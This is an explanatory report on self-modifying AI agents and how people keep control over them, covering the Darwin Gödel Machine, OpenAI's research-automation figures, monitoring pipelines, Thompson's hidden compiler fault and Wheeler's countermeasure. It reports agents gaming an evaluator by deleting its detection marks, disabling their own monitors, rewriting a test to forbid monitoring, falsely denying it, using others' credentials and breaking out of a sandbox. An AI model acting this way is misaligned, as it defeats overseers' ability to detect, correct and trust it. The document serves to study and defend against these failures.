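The improvements carried over to other models and benchmarks. The SWE-bench search used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead, the starting agent solved 19.0% of the tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. With o3-mini, the figures were 23.0% and 33.0%. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the one evolved on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent did less well on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5%.

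Zhang and colleagues also ran the search with parts removed. In one version, the starting agent made every change, so the search never used an improved agent to write the next one. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off. This is the best evidence in the experiment that better agents were also better at improving agents.

The other version had no archive and always changed the latest agent that still worked, so one bad change made further progress harder. With the archive, the search could recover from setbacks or build on a change that helped only later. Two of the changes that led to the best agent, in rounds 4 and 56, lowered the score.

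### An agent that removed the evidence

The researchers also tried to use the system to fix a safety problem. Agents sometimes reported using a tool, such as a test runner, when they had not. The evaluator detected these false reports using special marks in the agent's log, and the goal of the search was an agent that made fewer of them.

One agent got a high score by removing the marks that the evaluator used to detect false reports, although its instructions were to leave them alone. The evaluator therefore scored the problem as solved when it wasn't.

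Programs have cheated evaluators in similar ways before. One in Lehman and colleagues' collection deleted the stored answers. Cheating was easy here because the code that wrote the marks was part of the agent, and the agent's job was to rewrite itself. STOP's limits disappeared for the same reason. An evaluator therefore can't rely on evidence that comes from code the agent can change.

Zhang and colleagues kept every version of the code, so they could compare versions to find out what had happened. They ran all the agents in a sandbox and reported no signs of malicious behaviour.

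### Successors in 2026

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change its own search, which followed fixed, human-written rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. Several newer systems relax this restriction or improve on the rules.

*Hyperagents* (2026) goes furthest. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), it also makes the procedure that produces modifications editable, as an earlier system called Gödel Agent did. The same source says that the gains from *Hyperagents* extend across several domains. If the system finds a better way to produce changes, it can use that method for all later ones. But the procedure becomes harder to audit, because someone investigating a bad change would also have to work out which version of the procedure produced it.

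The Huxley-Gödel Machine changes how the search judges an agent. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it uses a measure based on *clades*, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 40% of its tasks and its descendants average 35%, while agent B solves 35% and its descendants average 45%. The Darwin Gödel Machine would favour A if both had the same number of children. A clade-based measure favours B because its descendants do better. This change seems sensible, since the search is meant to find agents that are good starting points. The two setbacks in the Darwin Gödel Machine's best lineage show that an agent's own score can be a poor guide to that.

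Live-SWE-agent starts with a simple harness and writes new tools for itself while it works on a task. It avoids a two-week search to evolve an agent in advance, but has little opportunity to test a change before using it.

All these systems mainly change the harness. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future version could rewrite its training script and produce a new model, but they did not try this because of its cost and complexity.

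### Research tasks at OpenAI

AI companies already use agents to help build new models, with people directing the work. The most detailed public figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026. In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could complete 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months.

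Results varied widely by type of work. This table combines OpenAI's figures with others from the same study in a Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), and in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*:

| Work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Watching training runs for problems | 79% |
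| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models | 25% |

Agents did worst at the third of the four layers, writing the code that trains and serves models. But these rates exclude work that people and agents did together, such as the changes GPT-5.6 Sol helped make to OpenAI's serving software. An earlier report in the series, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), found that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months.

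The improvement since March may not all come from better models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. They might have learned to avoid tasks that agents fail at, which would raise the figures, or started assigning harder ones, which would lower them. In the September report, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the uncertain cases. TechRadar adds that seemingly finished work can need substantial correction, which a classifier might miss.

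People still supply most of the ideas. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some pretraining researchers (who work on the first and largest stage of training) said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another came up with the main idea alone but said the idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

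Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's. In the Bun port, Claude rewrote software that Anthropic relies on, but this is only one project.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had interfered with the fourth layer. In two cases, an agent doing an ordinary coding job inside the company weakened the monitoring meant to detect its misbehaviour. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, one agent had been told not to send workplace chat messages and decided that this instruction covered security alerts too. Three days later, another agent removed a monitor while copying existing code, then wrongly denied it. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports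 that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

OpenAI did not rate the two incidents among its most severe. It says both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards, then took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. The agents may have followed their instructions too literally, or the models may tend to avoid monitoring and look for a justification. OpenAI is testing for this but says it has no satisfying explanation yet.

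Two cases are too few to settle the question. The false denial is suspicious, but agents also misreport their work when monitoring isn't involved, as in Microsoft's experiment with the Angular library. It would help to know how often agents misread instructions unrelated to monitoring. If they drop ordinary features just as often, carelessness is the more likely explanation.

Either explanation is a problem for anyone who lets agents rewrite software. The agent was copying code, as a porting agent does on a larger scale, and it left out the monitor, which the program did not need in order to work. A rewrite like this will pass its tests unless one of them checks that the monitor is still running.

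### Do the gains compound?

If an AI system gets better at improving itself, each improvement might make the next one easier. Suppose each round makes the system 1% better and the gains multiply. It then doubles in 70 rounds, because 1.01⁷⁰ ≈ 2. But the outcome depends heavily on whether the gains stay the same size:

| Gain in each round | Improvement after 70 rounds |
|---|---|
| 1%, then each gain 5% smaller than the last | 1.2 times |
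| 1% every time | 2 times |
| 1%, then each gain 5% larger than the last | 240 times |

In the first case, the total gain never exceeds about 22%. In the third, the system doubles after 31 rounds and improves by 29% in the 70th round alone. So small differences in how the gains change matter much more than the size of the first gain.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench score grew about 2.5-fold over 80 rounds, an average compound growth rate of 1.15% a round. At that rate, it would have reached 100% after another 61 rounds and could not have risen further. Because benchmark scores have a maximum, they are a poor measure of whether improvement could continue indefinitely.

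One good reason to expect the gains to shrink is that a harness can only make better use of the model it has. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying model's abilities limit their system. In the 16 months after their paper, the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose to 97%, probably mainly because of better models.

A fixed evaluator also limits the gains. Once an agent passes most of the tests, the remaining failures provide little guidance, and exploiting gaps in the tests becomes a relatively easier way to raise the score. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that scores better on coding tasks is also better at modifying itself. This is plausible when the score is 20%, but less certain when it is close to 100% and the remaining tasks are unusual or faulty.

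The work that agents can't do is another limit. If agents do a fraction p of the work s times as fast as people, and people do the rest at the old speed, the whole job speeds up by

1 / (1 − p + p/s)

If agents do half the work ten times as fast, research goes 1.8 times as fast. Even if they did that half instantly, research would go only twice as fast. In its September report, OpenAI expects the bottleneck to become the tasks hardest to automate, along with the computing power agents need for experiments. Safety problems can also slow research. In July, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after agents compromised its research infrastructure.

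The argument for larger gains is that all of these limits can change. Companies replace their models every few months, and agents now help to build the replacements. Improvements to a harness can also carry over to a new model. The Darwin Gödel Machine's changes added 30 points with the model used in the search and about 40 with the next Claude model. Researchers can write harder benchmarks, and systems like *Hyperagents* can change how they search. The share of work that agents can do is also rising. If that share, p in the formula above, rises from 50% to 90% and agents are still ten times as fast, the speed-up increases from 1.8 to 5.3.

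So far, progress at OpenAI appears to have sped up much less than its use of agents has. The Russian article reports that agent working time per researcher grew elevenfold, from half a working day to 5.7 working days for each calendar day. According to Infobae, that rise began in May. On Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities, OpenAI measured progress of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI had estimated 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's figure is only 17% higher, and the two figures come from different versions of the index.

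However, this comparison mostly covers a period when agents did little of the work. According to OpenAI's September report, the total running time of its research agents was less than its researchers' working time until June 2026, but 3.1 times as much by mid-August. New models take months to develop, so most of the effect of this work would not have appeared in the index yet.

Naam makes a stronger case for slow progress. Some forecasts imply that by 2027, AI systems will complete tasks that take a person years. Naam notes that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than those forecasts predicted. This is compatible with the large rise in OpenAI's success rates, because an agent can go from failing most long tasks to completing a third of them without becoming reliable at any. Reliability probably matters more for compounding,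 because if an agent makes ten changes in a row to its own software and gets each one right 80% of the time, all ten will be right only 11% of the time, unless something catches the mistakes.

That makes the evaluator the hardest limit to remove safely. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the tasks evolve along with the agents, so that the agents never run out of things to learn. But if agents can influence the tests, a rising score might mean only that the tests are getting easier. The agent that removed the marks shows how easily this can happen.

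## Human control over changes to an agent's own software

Software teams already have controls that would have kept the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent from removing the marks that exposed its false reports. If an agent is going to rewrite its own harness, whoever is responsible for the job can take five steps:

1. Keep the tests, evaluator, logs and monitors where the agent cannot write.
2. Have somebody other than the author approve any change to them.
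3. Record who or what made each change.
4. Release the new version in stages.
5. Keep an older version that people can restore.

Most of the evidence comes from incidents and from experiments on single steps. It shows why each step is useful, but not how much risk the whole procedure removes.

### Keeping the checks out of reach

For the harness rewrite, the permissions might look like this:

| Part | What the agent can do |
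|---|---|
| Its copy of the harness code | Read and edit |
| Visible tests | Read and run |
| Hidden tests | Nothing |
| Evaluator | Submit code and receive a score |
| Logs | Nothing, because a separate program writes them |
| Monitors and the list of people they alert | Nothing |

Making files read-only does not fully protect an evaluator, because new code that runs in the same process can redefine what counts as equal, as some agents in ImpossibleBench did. It is safer to run the new code on a separate machine and let the evaluator see only the output. Logs also need protection, because a harness normally writes the log of its own sessions and a faulty harness could leave things out. A recorder placed between the harness and the model would save every prompt and reply, whichever version of the harness was running.

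According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), an OpenAI agent that removed a monitor in October also replaced the test that required monitoring with one that required that there be none. The project's tests would then have failed if anybody had put the monitor back.

The main drawback is delay when a check does need to change. For example, an old test expected Bun to reject a deeply nested file, but the Rust version could read it, so somebody had to correct the test. Under this rule, the agent would have to stop and ask.

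### Approval by somebody else

The agent should not approve changes to its own software. Preferably, neither should the person who gave it the job, because they may be keen to see it finished. An author who misunderstands a requirement can easily write a test with the same mistake, as SkyWalking's main agent sometimes did.

The version control system should refuse changes to protected files from the agent's account until a person approves them. Instructing the agent not to change those files is weaker protection. An OpenAI agent removed a monitor that another agent had told it never to disable.

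Having a second model review changes costs less than having a person do it, but the second model may miss the same faults as the first. OpenAI requires an AI reviewer, called Auto-Review, for all internal use of Codex. Help Net Security reports that Auto-Review was already supposed to block attempts to get around security measures, and that OpenAI has now given it specific instructions about monitoring. Such a reviewer can reject bad changes quickly, but a person should still approve any change to a protected file.

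The time people spend reviewing changes depends on how much code is protected. If 1% of the million lines added to Bun had been in protected files, a person reading 200 lines an hour would have needed about 50 hours to check them.

### A record of every change

For each change, the record should include the model, the version of the harness, the instructions, the session log and the person who approved it. Someone who finds a fault can then look for other faults that agents introduced under the same instructions. The record should also include the messages agents send each other, because requirements can change as agents pass them on. In the same OpenAI incident, the agent handed the job to another agent and gave it a looser version of the monitoring rule.

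Each agent should have its own account, or the record of changes may show the wrong author. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that audits found models using other people's credentials to complete tasks.

The 690 million tokens that Bun's agents generated come to roughly 3 gigabytes of text, which is cheap to store. Reading them would take a person about 35,000 hours, so in practice people would search the logs only when something went wrong.

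A good record also lets somebody rebuild the program exactly. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) describes many failed attempts to recreate the compiler shipped with Fedora, a version of Linux. The Fedora project had not recorded enough about how it built the compiler, and some of the software it had used was not part of the release.

### Releasing in stages and going back

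A new harness could start in a sandbox with copies of old tasks, then handle a small share of real sessions, and only then replace the old one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar sequence for new models, from research to internal use to outside users, with a safety review before each move. During research, the models train without live internet access. OpenAI also tests the barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to break out.

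During a staged release, the monitor should stay on the old runtime until the new one has proved reliable. If the agent and its monitor moved to a new runtime on the same day, one fault could disable both.

Staged releases take time, three months in Bun's case, and a small trial can still miss rare faults.

If a fault gets through, people need to be able to restore the old version without the agent's help, because an agent with a broken harness may be unable to repair itself. Some of the agents that the Darwin Gödel Machine produced could no longer edit code. The team has to save the old program along with its settings and the libraries it needs, and should practise restoring it.

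Restoring an earlier version of the software also restores its bugs, including any security holes that attackers have since learned about. It may fail if the new version has saved data in a format that the old one can't read, and it can't unsend an email or make a leaked password secret again. If the fault was in training code, restoring the old code doesn't fix a model already trained with the faulty code, so the developer has to keep the previous model too.

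### Thompson's hidden fault

Restoring an old version helps only if that version is sound, and reading its source code doesn't always reveal whether it is. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) showed how a compiler can contain a fault that appears nowhere in its source.

The C compiler is written in C, so programmers use each version to compile the next. Information can therefore remain in the executable after it has been removed from the source. For example, `\v` in C stands for a vertical tab, which is character number 11. If the existing compiler doesn't recognise `\v`, a programmer can write in the source that it means 11 and compile that. The new compiler recognises `\v`, so the programmer can then change the source to define `\v` as `\v`. The number 11 is no longer in the source, but every later version still translates `\v` correctly, because the compiler that builds it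 fills in the 11.

An attacker could use the same trick to hide a fault:

1. Add code to the compiler's source that recognises `login`, the program that checks passwords, and makes the compiled version accept a secret password as well as the real one.
2. Add more code that recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both additions whenever somebody compiles it.
3. Compile this source and install the result as the official compiler.
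4. Delete both additions from the source.

The source is now clean, but every compiler built from it with the official compiler will contain both additions. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect people from an untrusted program. He added that a program loader, or even a processor's microcode, could hide a fault in the same way.

This applies to an agent's runtime as much as to `login`. People could approve every line of a new runtime's source and still release a version with a fault inserted by the compiler. Restoring an older version would not help if the same compiler had built it. Reviewing the source will never find such a fault, but it is much less likely than a permission check left out by accident, because someone has to create it deliberately.

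### Wheeler's method

Wheeler's answer is to use an independent compiler, which is unlikely to contain the same hidden fault. Henry Spencer had suggested the idea in 1998, inspired by an exercise that McKeeman and others had devised for finding compiler bugs. Wheeler worked out the method's assumptions, proved that it works when they hold, and tested it.

Let A be the compiler under suspicion, s its source code and T the independent compiler. Write c(s, X) for the program that results from compiling s with the compiler X. In the simplest case, where A was its own builder, the method has four steps:

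1. Check that A can reproduce itself, so that c(s, A) = A. If it can't, something about the build is not under control and the comparison in step 4 will fail anyway.
2. Compile the source with the independent compiler: B = c(s, T).
3. Compile the source again with the result: C = c(s, B).
4. Compare C with A, bit for bit.

B will almost certainly differ from A, because T translates source code into different machine instructions than A does. But A and B come from the same source, so they should do the same thing when they run. If both compile s, they should produce identical output. A's output is A itself, from step 1, and B's output is C, so C and A should match.

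If A contained Thompson's fault, it would have copied the fault into its output. B came from T, so B would have no fault to copy, and C would differ from A. If a different compiler originally built A, step 2 uses the source of that compiler instead.

The method works only if T compiles s correctly and the compiler always produces the same output from the same input. T can be slow or lack features, since it has only one program to compile. It could even contain a hidden fault, as long as the fault does not affect how it compiles s.

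Wheeler first tried the method on tcc, a small C compiler, with the widely used GCC as the independent compiler. The results did not match. After much work, Wheeler traced the difference to a bug in how tcc handled certain small numbers and to tcc storing some 10-byte numbers in 12 bytes without setting the last two. After Wheeler corrected for both, the files were identical. Neither cause was malicious, so a mismatch is a reason to investigate but does not prove sabotage.

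The method also worked on a Lisp compiler into which another researcher had deliberately put a fault like Thompson's. The comparison found a mismatch, and the differing passage showed that the compiler was looking for a login program, which a compiler has no legitimate need to do. Finally, Wheeler applied the method to version 3.0.4 of GCC, using a compiler from Intel. He used this older version because Intel's compiler could not easily compile the newer ones he tried.

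A match shows only that the program corresponds to its source. If the source contains a fault, both copies will contain it and will still match, so somebody has to review the source, although that is much easier than reviewing machine code.

### Does this work for tools written by AI?

The method works the same way whoever wrote the compiler. Carlini's agents wrote their C compiler in Rust, so it can't compile itself. Somebody could check it by using an independent compiler to build the Rust compiler from source, using that Rust compiler to build the C compiler, and comparing the output with the original. The same procedure could check the Rust version of Bun, as long as its build gives identical results each time.

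AI might also make the method easier to use by writing the second compiler, since it can be hard to find an existing one that handles the same source. Carlini's compiler cost about $20,000, and the second compiler doesn't have to produce fast code. But if the same model wrote both compilers, they might not be independent enough.

Comparing independently made versions bit for bit does not work on the agent itself. A model often gives different answers to the same request, so two agents that port the same program will write different code even if both ports are correct. Testers can compare how the ports behave, but a difference in their bits does not show a fault. Nor can anyone check a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, by independently training a second model, because the second model's weights would differ even if neither model had a hidden fault.

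For most AI-written software, the bigger risk is a fault that is visible in the source but nobody notices. Wheeler's method can't help with such faults, but a machine-checked proof can help when they violate a property that somebody has specified.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic commit to

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous capability. If a model reaches the High level, OpenAI promises not to release it without first sufficiently reducing the associated risks. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is its first released model to reach the High level for AI self-improvement.

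OpenAI also monitors its models during training. For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, monitoring now covers all evaluations, all internal use of Codex, and all runs of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) gives the most detailed account. For most other activity, a quick program checks for worrying patterns inside the model and passes whatever it flags, plus a random 5% of the rest, to a second model, which reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions. If the second model finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reviews the full history and, for sensitive work, compares it with network records before deciding whether to alert a person.

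Reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex sessions skip the first check and go straight to the second model. That model checks them at the end of each turn and whenever an agent condenses its history, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking*. OpenAI is moving towards a check at least every 30 minutes.

The expansion followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had no misalignment monitoring switched on for that test. When OpenAI replayed the recorded behaviour through the new system, it raised an alert about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the real agents reached Hugging Face. A real case in September is better evidence, because the replay was OpenAI's own reconstruction of an attack it already knew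 about. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the monitors detected within 15 minutes that a model had reached the internet, and that a person began investigating three minutes later.

The alerts also influence training. OpenAI says it uses them in deciding whether to continue a run, change it or pause it.

These measures require more computing and delay training. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing at about 20% during development. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

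Anthropic publishes regular risk reports on all its models and a shorter assessment with each new one. One danger it considers is an AI system that people rely on heavily and that has access to sensitive assets, can act on its own and can conceal what it does. An agent that maintains a company's internal code could fit that description. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, Anthropic rated the overall risk from misaligned behaviour as very low and judged that the model was not close to replacing the company's research staff.

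Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's monitoring of the model's use inside the company. Fewer than 100 in every million monitored responses (0.01%) involved attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately. Anthropic says these attempts were aimed at finishing the user's task and that it found no attempts to evade oversight. However, Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and its findings exclude any attempts that the monitoring missed.

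### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft's draft code for its own models, published in September 2026, would require them to accept interruption, correction and shutdown. Expansión's *Microsoft pone límite a sus futuros modelos de IA* (2026) reports that a model working on its own would need an agreed stopping point, could not restart without fresh authorisation, and could not widen its own goals or permissions. An agent that gave itself extra access while rewriting its harness would break these rules, even if the new harness worked perfectly.

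Users and businesses that deploy Microsoft's models could not override the requirements in its draft code of conduct, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026). Microsoft has not yet trained any model on the code, and plans to revise the draft and use it from 2027. NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms* reports that the company calls the code a "north star" and accepts that written rules alone can't guarantee behaviour. File permissions and separate monitors would still be necessary, because they work even when a model breaks the rules.

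### What the law requires

Here is how the main rules stood in early December 2026:

| Rule | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Makes large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force, with a voluntary code of practice | Makes developers assess and reduce serious risks from the most capable models |
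| US SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Would put government evaluators inside AI companies |

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to TensorFeed, these companies must explain how they protect their models from theft and cyberattack, and must publish a summary of their risk assessment before deploying a new model.

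A rule that applies only at release would miss much of the risk from self-modification, since a company can use an agent on its own code for months before selling the agent. Existing laws seem to cover more than release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the California and EU rules, mainly covers released models but also covers some internal use, where the danger is that a model might get around oversight. These laws mostly require companies to assess risks and describe their safeguards, so the companies still choose who approves a change and which files an agent can edit.

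The SAFE AI Act would go further, making developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties and letting the government limit how fast capabilities grow, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in Transformer. Evaluators inside a company could see how it uses agents on its own software, which outsiders normally can't. But the draft has only one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

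### Can human approval keep pace?

At their fastest, Bun's agents wrote 1,300 lines a minute, or 78,000 an hour. Keeping up would take 390 people if each could read 200 lines an hour. If a company requires human approval for every change, people will probably approve changes they haven't read, which is worse than having no approval because it looks like a safeguard. OpenAI also found that when agents work for days or weeks, checking each action separately is not enough to reveal what they are trying to do overall.

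If people approve only changes to protected files, the job stays manageable, but a fault in ordinary code, such as a bug in the runtime, can still break a protected check without changing the check's own code. The team can reduce this risk by testing the checks after every change. For example, it could have the new version attempt something forbidden, then confirm that the attempt fails and that a person receives an alert.

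Another reply is that software can select which cases people review. OpenAI's earlier monitoring system covered tens of millions of agent runs in its first five months, and only about 1,000 conversations needed human review, according to Entrelíneas' *Dos agentes de inteligencia artificial de OpenAI* (2026). That is about seven a day, which a small team could handle.

The low number is reassuring only if the monitor rarely misses bad runs, and catching them may be getting harder. The Stack quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning often leaves out evidence a monitor needs. People can check for misses by reading a random sample of the runs the monitor passed. If they read 300 and find nothing wrong, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the passed runs are bad (the rule of three), though they could overlook the same problems as the monitor.

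Companies can also slow the agents down. OpenAI did this when it paused training, and Microsoft says it will accept less capable models if keeping people in control requires it. Slowing down is much easier in a rewrite than in a race to build the next model. Sumner's agents finished in 11 days a job that would have taken a small team a year, so even if careful approval had tripled that time, the port would have taken only about a month.
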